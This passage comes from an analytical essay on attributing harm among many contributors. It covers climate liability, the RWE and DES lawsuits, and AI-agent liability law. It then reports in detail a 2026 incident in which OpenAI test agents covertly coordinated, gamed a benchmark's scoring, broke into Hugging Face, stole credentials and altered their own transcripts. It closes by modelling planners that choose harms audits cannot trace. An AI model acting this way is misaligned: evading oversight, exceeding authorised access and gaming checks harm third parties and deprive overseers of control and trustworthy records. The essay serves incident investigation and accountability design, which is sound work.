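| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

The ranges are wide, but even the 99% ranges for these five companies exclude zero, so the model gives much better evidence that each company contributed than of how much it contributed.

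The evidence is weaker for single events, which are what most people sue over. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For Russia in 2010, the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion, which doesn't establish that Chevron's emissions did any economic harm there. Many of the poorest and hottest regions also have no continuous local income records, so Callahan and Mankin estimate incomes there from national figures and satellite measurements of night-time light.

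### Removing a company first or last

Suppose companies A and B each emit 10 units. Ten units cause a loss of €1 billion, but 20 units cause €4 billion, because damage rises faster than emissions.

| Step | Loss before | Loss after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A while B still emits | €4 billion | €1 billion | €3 billion |
| Remove A after removing B | €1 billion | €0 | €1 billion |

A accounts for €3 billion if we remove it first and €1 billion if we remove it last. Callahan and Mankin always remove a company first, while the others are still emitting. If we did this for both A and B, together they would owe €6 billion for a loss of €4 billion. Removing each one last would leave half the loss unpaid. The Shapley value averages the two amounts and assigns each company €2 billion.

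The double count grows with the number of companies. If the loss rises with the square of total emissions, as it does here, the bills of *n* equal companies add up to 2 − 1/*n* times the actual loss. That is 1.5 times for two companies and almost twice for 111.

The order in which emitters are removed hardly affects the published climate figures. Removing all the investor-owned companies alone avoids about $14 trillion of losses, removing all the state-owned ones alone avoids about the same amount, and removing both groups avoids $28 trillion. The figures add up this way because global heat losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of total emissions since 1850. The order could matter far more for a town whose sea wall holds until the water reaches a certain height.

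The overlap is obvious when whole events are counted instead of money. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The researchers attribute half of the increase in heatwave intensity since 1850–1900 to the 180 producers together. They also find that each producer's emissions were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate.

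If each of the 180 producers accounted for only 16 heatwaves, the total would be 2,880, over 13 times the number studied. The same heatwaves must therefore be counted for many producers, so the counts can't be used to divide the cost of the harm among them. According to Scientific American, the estimates for single companies are also often very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

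### Disputes over the baseline

The estimated losses depend on the start date. Callahan and Mankin estimate that a company responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if they count from 1850. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first known accurate projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion from 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus. The physics is the same for all three dates, so choosing one means deciding when a company should have known better. Callahan and Mankin leave that question of fault to the courts.

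It is also unclear what a world without Chevron would look like. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant, but if Chevron had never drilled, its rivals would probably have sold some of the same oil. They reply that the experiment could equally represent a world in which Chevron kept producing oil but prevented or removed its emissions. That baseline is coherent, but it would have been hard to achieve for most of the twentieth century.

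Callahan and Mankin accept that fossil fuels made people much richer, but they don't subtract those benefits from the heat losses. They argue that the companies have already been paid for the energy, that the heat losses fall hardest on people who benefited least, and that a medicine's usefulness doesn't excuse its manufacturer for failing to warn of side effects. The last argument is again about fault. It may justify making a company pay, but the $1.98 trillion figure covers only heat losses, so it doesn't estimate Chevron's overall effect on the world's income.

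Finally, someone other than the producer usually burns the fuel. If a power station burns a tonne of coal, the emissions required both the mine and the power station, so both pass the but-for test. An auditor who drew up one list of producers and another of power companies would count many tonnes twice. In Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, Mankin defends the focus on producers by saying that the big companies knew about the damage from their own research and hid it. This is a reason to blame producers more than drivers, but it does not show that producers contributed more.

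### A Peruvian farmer sues a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in the Peruvian Andes, below a glacial lake that he fears will flood as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he put RWE's share of global emissions at 0.38% and asked the company for about €17,000, the same share of the cost of protecting his property.

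This is the volume rule from the polluted lake, and it can divide the cost without a climate model, though it requires an agreed total. *Haftung für globale Emissionen*, a summary by the German parliament's research service, gives RWE's share as 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions or 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. The second figure would reduce the claim to about €10,700.

The first court, in Essen, dismissed the case in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges found no causation because the danger would have existed even without RWE's emissions. Lliuya appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (2025) held that his claim had a sound legal basis but ruled against him because he had not proved a concrete danger to his house.

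The court's experts put the risk of a flood reaching the property at "1 per cent over the next 30 years", according to RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025). Lliuya's expert wanted to adjust for thawing permafrost, which weakens the rock above the lake. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that this would have raised the probability of a flood wave to 10% or even 20%. The court rejected the adjustment. Because it found no imminent danger, it did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting of this glacier.

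It nevertheless set out at length why RWE could have been liable. In Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer describe three parts of that reasoning that matter for attribution:

- Every emission adds to climate risks, so without RWE's emissions the risk would be slightly lower.
- A contribution is large enough to count if it is large compared with those of other emitters. RWE's qualifies, while those of households and farms do not.
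- RWE could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s at the latest.

The Essen judges had asked whether the danger would disappear without RWE's emissions, and the Hamm judges asked whether it would be any smaller. The Hamm test avoids the problem of overdetermined harm, because removing a tiny contribution can reduce the risk of a flood without preventing it. But almost everyone on Earth would count as a cause under that test, so the court needed its second condition to limit who could be sued.

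RWE also argued that it had complied with the law. In a statement quoted by SpaceDaily, the company said it would be an "irreconcilable contradiction" for the state to permit emissions and later impose liability for them. Grimm and Schirmer report that the court disagreed, because conduct that public law allows can still wrong a neighbour under private law. By the same reasoning, an organisation that carries out an approved plan could not rely on the approval alone as a defence.

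The ruling is weaker support for future claims than this may suggest. Lower courts in Germany don't have to follow it, and the remarks on causation weren't needed to decide the case. Grimm and Schirmer also favour this kind of liability, and the judgment cites Schirmer's book. They think a neighbour living closer to the river might have won. As of May 2025, no climate case anywhere had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

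### Two hundred makers of one drug

American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic form of oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration ordered companies to stop marketing it for that purpose and to warn that pregnant women should not take it. The drug could cause cancer in daughters exposed to it before birth, but the disease took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. By then, few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The companies all used the same formula and kept no records of who took their pills, and pharmacists dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

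Judith Sindell sued several of the makers after having a malignant tumour removed. The Supreme Court of California decided her case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), by four votes to three. The judges were deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so they assumed her allegations about the companies were true.

Sindell relied mainly on a 1948 case, *Summers v. Tice*, in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit his eye, but nobody could tell which. The court made each hunter liable for all the damage unless he could prove the shot wasn't his, since otherwise both would have escaped liability. Sindell's case differed because only five of about 200 companies were part of her appeal, whereas both hunters had been in court, and quite possibly none of the five had made the pills her mother took.

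The court therefore adapted the rule. If a woman sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each pays a part of her damages equal to its share of the market. A company is not liable if it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

Suppose three companies sold 50%, 30% and 20% of a drug that injured 1,000 women, each of whom lost $100,000. The 20% company probably injured about 200 of them, causing $20 million of harm. Under the market-share rule, it pays each of the 1,000 women $20,000, or $20 million in total. That total is about right, but the company pays too little to the women it injured and too much to the rest.

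Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent, because a company could have to pay even when it very likely played no part in the woman's injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the damage its own DES had caused. This holds only if every company's pills were equally dangerous, which was plausible for DES because they all used the same formula.

Emitters and drug makers therefore pay by share for different reasons. RWE contributed a little to the warming that everyone experiences, and its share is an estimate of how much. A drug maker either supplied a woman's pills or didn't, so its share is an estimate of the probability that it did. The drug maker case applies when an auditor has lost the record of which plan was carried out, because each plan's share is then an estimate of the probability that it was the one. If the auditor knows that 40 plans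 drained the same reserve, each plan's share is an estimate of how much it contributed, as with RWE.

### Paying without finding the cause

Under *joint and several liability*, the rule in *Summers*, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of the liable parties. Whoever pays can usually try to recover part of it from the others. The table shows what this means for one of the women if she has a $100,000 loss and can't identify the maker.

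| Rule | What she can collect | If the 30% company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| She must prove who made the pills | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 from any of the three | $100,000 |
| Market share | $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 | $70,000 |

Claimants prefer the second rule. In a lawsuit over the 2017 hurricanes, quoted in a presentation by Callahan and Mankin, towns in Puerto Rico allege that oil companies caused the storms "jointly and severally". If Lliuya had won on that basis, RWE could have owed the whole cost of the protection, about €4.5 million, instead of €17,000.

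None of these payments depends on finding the cause. At least one of the two hunters paid for a shot that hit nobody, and a court can make a DES company pay 20% without finding out who supplied the pills. An organisation therefore can't learn from such a judgment which approval to withdraw.

The market-share rule also discourages companies from selling a dangerous drug but does little to reward them for making it safer. Suppose the 20% company finds a way to prevent 100 of the injuries, which saves society $10 million. Its own bill falls only from $20 million to $18 million, and its competitors save the other $8 million. It has a much better reason to stop selling the drug, because its share then falls to zero.

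Under joint and several liability, a wealthy company may have to pay for a bankrupt partner's carelessness, so it has a strong reason to check whom it works with. That incentive was little help with DES, because the drug's makers had no control over each other. It would be more useful where one company chooses the others.

Market-share liability also gives a company little reason to keep records. With perfect records, the company with a 20% share would pay 200 women $100,000 each. With no records, it would pay 1,000 women $20,000 each. Either way it pays $20 million, but keeping records adds an expense.

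### Harm involving several AI agents

Replaying a system of AI agents without one company's agents would resemble the climate experiment, but the remaining agents, unlike the atmosphere, might react to the change. A replay that left out these reactions could produce a badly wrong estimate of the missing agents' contribution.

Legal rules need less information, but Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that most rules for AI assume a single agent. With one agent, one company develops the system, another deploys it and someone uses it, so a court has a short list of parties to consider. In her example, company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls on company Z's. Harm can come from how the three interact even though no human chose that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know the other two were involved.

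California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle which of X, Y and Z should pay. Courts could treat them as joint wrongdoers, but dividing fault would require a record of what the agents sent each other, and most systems don't keep one.

She proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that leads back to its developer. Legislators would then choose whether to make liability joint, divide it in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the delegating agent is mainly responsible. That presumption seems promising because it puts the cost on a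 company that can choose which other agents to use.

These logs would not have connected the hospital's two plans, because the systems that proposed them never handed work to each other. Dividing the harm by volume wouldn't work either, since the two plans have no common unit like a tonne or a pill. Dividing it by share would work much better for the 40 plans that drew on the fuel reserve.

Before dividing harm, a court has to know which agents were involved. *How to Count AIs* explains that this is hard because an AI has no body, can copy or split itself, and may consist of several instances based on different models. The article distinguishes *thin* identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which separates one lasting agent with coherent goals from another. Thin identity is enough to make someone pay for the harm, but thick identity matters if the law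 tries to influence agents directly, because a penalty has to reach the same agent that will make the next decision.

The article's solution is an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which could hold property and be sued in its own name. An AI would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any AI with control could spend the company's money. This depends on AIs responding to incentives much as predicted in the article.

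Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the law needs only limited changes. He sees the causal problems of AI as similar to those in medical malpractice, which courts already handle even though it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. The comparison works well when one system advises on one patient, but it helps less when two systems each gave acceptable advice and the harm came from following both.

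The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, an injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. A business can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage.

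Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. A court presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. A court also presumes that the product was defective if the business fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The business can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts use them to decide cases when the evidence is insufficient, so an auditor should not treat a presumed cause as an established one.

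The Directive also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. Suppose the hospital's two plans came from AI systems sold by different suppliers. A patient might argue that the first supplier should have expected hospitals to use its stock-planning system alongside software that transfers patients, and that a system unable to check for transfers was defective. If both systems were defective and contributed to the injury, the patient could claim the full amount from either supplier. Because the Directive covers only defective products, a claim about the reviewers' decisions to approve the plans would depend on national law.

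## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: tracing harm through 1,200 agents

Unlike the systems behind the hospital's two plans, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 exchanged messages and files, more than 70,000 in all. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had authorised the tests, but nobody had approved the attack.

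The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Many agents that got stuck discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. A reviewer who approved any one run would have done so on the understanding that the agent would work alone.

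The attack was probably an interaction harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents in the projects that led to the attack reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. The outside investigators traced what the agents did, but the account of OpenAI's staff decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

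### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation that turned up Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own inquiry had found the name of an OpenAI server.

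This attribution is fairly secure because two companies' separate records matched, but it also took some luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the attack, so the company might have taken longer to find the connection if its agents had stopped on July 13.

### Looking for a ringleader

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow work as it passed from one agent to another.

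One agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), looks at first like a ringleader. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to its assignments. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

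These figures measure the agent's influence on the board, not on the attack. Most of its assignments were about how to make cheating look legitimate to the program that scored the tests. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when the attack spread. The investigators say the agent was not a primary coordinator of the attack.

The investigators don't say whether the attack would have happened without PHASEONE[big], but I think their evidence suggests it could have. A different agent, the one that had founded the board, seems to have started the search for Hugging Face credentials. The investigators also had an AI classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and only 25 as joining because of an assignment or a division of labour. But PHASEONE[big] organised much of the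 work on deceiving the scoring program, and the attack grew out of that work. Without PHASEONE[big], fewer agents might have been on the board two days later.

The board's founder is not a much better candidate. It posted its first message at around 23:00 UTC on July 8, unaware that other agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere in the same store about five hours earlier. If two groups came up with the idea independently within a few hours, the idea probably didn't depend on either of them.

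The strongest candidate may be an agent called 38148c. It found working credentials on July 10, and early the next morning it found the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation among agents already established on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. But OpenAI reports that other agents had found and used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so another agent might well have done the same in July. 38148c's record is also mixed. It vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because the plan would have meant manipulating a person.

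The agents had developed their own form of review, in which one would announce a plan and wait for vetoes. One agent waited about 40 seconds, received no objection and went ahead. A plan could therefore have other agents' approval without anyone in authority having seen it. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, but the attack continued.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine, which created something close to an accidental removal test. By then or soon after, all eleven of the agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents copying private source code from Hugging Face almost a day later. The attack continued without those coordinators, but this is weak evidence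 about how much they mattered, because many other agents stopped at the same time and the remaining ones could still use the access that the coordinators had helped to gain.

Dividing the harm equally among 700 participants would give each about 0.14%. An agent that joined briefly and found nothing would get the same share as 38148c. Shapley values would distinguish between them, but nobody can calculate them from a single week's events.

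### The human decisions

The human decisions matter more for prevention because OpenAI can change how it runs tests. The table lists six of these decisions, with the evidence from OpenAI's report.

| Decision | What OpenAI reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let many workloads share one credential for the package store | Agents used it to build an earlier message board in May | Order of events |
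| Use a benchmark with tasks that agents could not solve | 198 of 898 tasks were never solved, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them | Correlation |
| Give some agents very long working budgets | Agents set to reason for longer joined the board more often | Comparison of settings that OpenAI chose |
| Run the tests with reduced safeguards | The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall over 100-fold under production settings | Later experiment |
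| Advise on June 27 that a run need not stop | Staff had already linked it to a message board | None on what stopping would have changed |
| Resume the tests on July 7 | The agents began the attack in runs launched afterwards | But-for test, from the dates |

None of this evidence comes from a replay of the incident.

In May, agents used the shared credential to build the first board without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it to gain administrator powers over the store. After OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, agents still built another board, so they did not need the credential at that point to build it.

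The decision to share a credential may still have contributed to the attack through training, even though OpenAI had reversed it. OpenAI trained the research model that drove most of the attack while the first board existed. The company found that agents had occasionally learned to improvise channels like that board in training, and says this probably made the idea more obvious to them in July.

By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). Some of that gap is unsurprising, because an agent that has solved its task has little reason to discuss it. The ratio also covers only which tasks were discussed on the board, so it doesn't directly measure which agents joined the attack.

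The agents' reasoning supports a causal link. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons, but the quote doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. OpenAI could test the effect of the impossible tasks by removing the 198 tasks and running the rest in a secure copy of the environment, but its report describes no such test.

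OpenAI set the working budgets, so agents did not select themselves into the long runs. This makes the comparison between budgets more informative than the one between tasks, but it still doesn't separate the effect of persistence from the effect of having more time to come across the board.

**Reduced safeguards.** The 100-fold reduction comes from an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI compared the simple instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. It calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" fall this much, so the figure may be the best result rather than a typical one. Because both the instructions and the software changed, we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI also doesn't describe recreating a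 board with hundreds of other agents, although the example of other agents helped draw agents into the attack.

The choice of baseline matters here too. OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. An instruction to leave other companies' systems alone seems a fairer baseline than keeping the filters on, since it need not interfere with measuring how well a model can attack its assigned target.

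OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Neither claim comes from a replay of the attack. A blocked agent could have tried something else, and an early alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

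Staff received an alert on June 27 and traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. They advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity continued until it overloaded the store on July 4.

Stopping the run would not by itself have prevented the July attack. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 anyway and replaced it with an empty one, so the July agents started without the old messages. An earlier stop could have helped if it had led someone to ask why agents in separate tests were communicating, but the record contains no evidence either way.

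The decision to restart on July 7 passes the but-for test, because without the new runs there would have been no agents to carry out the July attack. But every other decision needed to launch those runs also passes, including the decision to buy the computers, so passing the test is little evidence of fault.

Fault depends on what the people who approved the restart knew. OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, and the agents then used one that nobody had known about. Restarting would look defensible if security flaws had been the only concern, but the agents' communication was a separate problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance at the time.

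Other OpenAI employees had noticed agents using a message board, first an internal team around May 26 and then the staff who responded on June 27. The reviewer of plan B was in a similar position if the cut in stock was on file but nobody had pointed it out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and is reviewing its processes separately. Its report attributes the June advice only to on-call staff and does not identify who approved the restart.

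Wijk and colleagues describe another easily missed condition, a warning in the instructions that an agent would fail if it used an unintended method. Within hours of the board's founding, its agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Because of the warning, they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring program worked, so the warning may have been one of the causes, even though it is entirely reasonable to warn a model not to cheat.

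### What the investigators could not examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement covered seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. It did not cover training, OpenAI's safeguards or the company's response. Nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They could therefore trace messages between agents but could not check why the agents behaved as they did, or whether the June 27 advice was sound.

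They also could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers had no access either. This is a sensible way to contain a model that has just attacked another company, but it rules out replaying the attack. Replaying it would also require a safe copy of Hugging Face's systems and many runs.

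OpenAI had picked out the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators thought many relevant agents might be missing, so they sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

On the third visit, the investigators received a much larger set, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set and found the exact action for 93 of them. They estimate that the final data includes a little over 90% of the board's activity, and that most of the gaps come from transcripts that were cut short or that lost entries when an agent's environment was reset.

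The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Errors of a few seconds hardly matter for a discovery that spread over several hours, but they could matter when two agents reported the same discovery at almost the same time. Inaccurate clocks similarly obscured the order of disconnections in the Spanish blackout.

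### Analysis by the model under investigation

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took time to discover. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make the deception clear. A second suggested that the first might have overstated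 the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

An auditor should not treat approval by fellow attackers as authorisation. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents, though they found no specific case of it. They expect some errors remain, but they could not have read this much material by hand in the time they had. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on part of the work, though it would not have removed the problem.

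### Altered transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain altered entries, in which the recorded result of a command is not what the command produced. All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. They found no case of an agent successfully changing earlier entries. But their search missed some alterations, including one by the board's founder, and a more careful alteration would have been harder to find.

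OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

For an audit, which entries were altered matters more than how many transcripts were. Small tests scattered through 96 transcripts barely affect the overall account, but a single false entry about who first used a stolen credential could mislead an auditor.

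Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing several records, at least one of which the agents could not change. The agents in July seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, and Hugging Face kept its own logs. The message board was less reliable evidence because the investigators' copy was made on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the store. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

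### The terms of access

Critics of the investigation thought an incident of this size needed far more than three people and six days. They objected that the scope excluded earlier and later break-ins at OpenAI and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also pointed out that OpenAI had influence over how the investigators wrote about it, because it could redact non-public information and decide whether to invite them back. Some praised the work but concluded that nobody should call the report independent.

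Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they took no payment beyond the free credits, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings and think the arrangement sets a strong precedent. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them broader data, without which they would have had data on less than a third of the activity.

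I find the critics more persuasive about the report's scope than about its findings. The tracing of messages includes checks that other investigators could repeat, and the report describes its errors openly. But under the terms, only the company that made the most important approvals described them. The panel on the Spanish blackout had a similar weakness, because its members included an expert from the grid operator.

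### Records for the next inquiry

METR had already published a list of questions for outside investigators to ask after an incident like this. The July agreement left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Some critics want investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. They suggest the law require companies to cooperate once an incident is serious enough.

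OpenAI's plan focuses on catching problems earlier. The company is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI will also define who may pause a test and who may approve its restart, which would make a decision like the one on July 7 easier to trace to a person.

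The investigators' difficulties suggest that logs should also record an accurate time for each action, stored where the agent cannot change it, and that each agent should have its own credential. A log that shows only a shared credential does not show which agent used it. The agents had the same problem on July 13, when one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 agents had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages.

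Srinivasan proposes logging every handover of work between agents, but a log of official handovers would have missed these messages because OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate at all. The logs would also have to cover any service that agents in separate tests could both reach. Investigators should be able to select transcripts with a simple search of the whole collection, since the company's first selection left out most of the activity. If the model is too dangerous to keep in use, the company could preserve a sealed copy for supervised experiments.

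The records of human decisions could be much shorter. For June 27 and July 7, an auditor would need to know who made each decision, which reports they had read, and whether anyone had told them that the agents were communicating.

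## AI planners that favour harms an audit cannot trace

The audits described so far do not account for planners changing their plans in response to being audited. People plan around the checks they expect, as builders do when they split a large development into applications small enough to avoid full review. An AI planner might do the same if its rewards depended on what auditors found. An organisation could penalise a planner for harm by lowering its reward in training, cutting its budget or replacing it with another system.

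Suppose a planner for a chain of hospitals has two ways to save money. Plan X closes a night pharmacy and needs one approval. Plan Y makes six small cuts to stock, deliveries and staff cover, each needing its own approval. Both plans save 10 units, but X does 8 units of harm and Y does 12. Auditors can trace 90% of the harm from X, but only 10% of the harm from Y because its six cuts cause harm together and no single one looks responsible.

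| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 10 |
| Harm | 8 | 12 |
| Share of the harm traced | 90% | 10% |
| Charge to the planner | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Savings minus charge | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Savings minus harm | 2 | −2 |

A planner that maximises savings minus the charge picks Y, even though Y does more harm than good. Without an audit, the planner would have valued both plans at 10 and had no reason to prefer the worse one.

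The planner picks Y only if auditors trace a sufficiently smaller share of the harm from Y than from X. If they traced only 10% of the harm from either plan, the planner's penalty would be 0.8 for X and 1.2 for Y, so it would pick X. If they traced more than 15% of the harm from X but still only 10% from Y, it would pick Y. An organisation that gets better at investigating single plans, but no better at investigating combinations, can therefore push its planner towards combinations. Better investigations would still discourage single plans that do more harm than good, so the overall effect depends on how often the planner has an alternative like Y.

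Larger penalties don't necessarily help. Multiplying every charge by five would raise the charge for X to 36 and the charge for Y to 6, so the planner would drop X and still gain 4 from Y. Economists who study crime often recommend larger penalties for offences that are harder to detect. Here, the auditors could divide each charge by the share of the harm they expect to trace, which gives 7.2 ÷ 0.9 = 8 for X and 1.2 ÷ 0.1 = 12 for Y. The planner would then pick X. But the auditors would need to know how much harm Y had done to know that they had traced only a tenth of it.

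### How a planner could come to prefer plan Y

Plans like Y could become the majority through selection, even if the planner never learned anything. The organisation only has to withdraw plans when auditors trace harm to them and reuse the rest. Suppose a company has 100 plans like X and 100 like Y, which together do 2,000 units of harm. Auditors catch 90 of the plans like X and 10 of those like Y. This reduces the harm at first, because the 100 surviving plans do 1,160 units. But if the company copies each survivor once to get back to 200 plans, it will have 20 like X and 180 like Y, which together will do 2,320 units of harm, more than before the audit.

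A planner can also learn from the penalties. For this to happen, the penalties have to feed into its training, it has to try plans like Y now and then, and enough audits have to finish for the difference to show. The main obstacle may be that audits are slow, since the inquiry into the Iberian blackout took ten months. The planner might learn that plans with many small parts earn more without having any concept of an audit.

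Deliberate planning requires a more capable system, one that can predict which harms auditors will trace and has a goal that a smaller charge would serve. But it does not need a history of penalties, so it could pick Y on its first attempt after reading the organisation's audit manual.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) mathematically models agents that weigh their rewards against their own share of responsibility. It uses Shapley values to set the shares and shows how to compute stable sets of strategies, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. In the main example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. Car 1's brakes fail 20% of the time and car 2's fail 60% of the time. If neither car tries to brake, car 1 gets a share of 0.64 and car 2 gets 0.24.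 Neither gets the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that both would have failed to stop even if they had tried to brake.

Car 2 gets the smaller share because it was less able to stop. If its brakes never failed, the same formula would give it a share of 0.6 instead of 0.24 for the same behaviour, and car 1's share would fall to 0.4. Mu and Najib think it reasonable that a car with better brakes should bear more responsibility, and it is, as long as nobody chooses the brakes to get a smaller share. An agent that did could reduce its share by making itself less able to prevent harm. A planner might do this by never requesting the stock records that would have revealed a danger.

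### Evidence from AI systems

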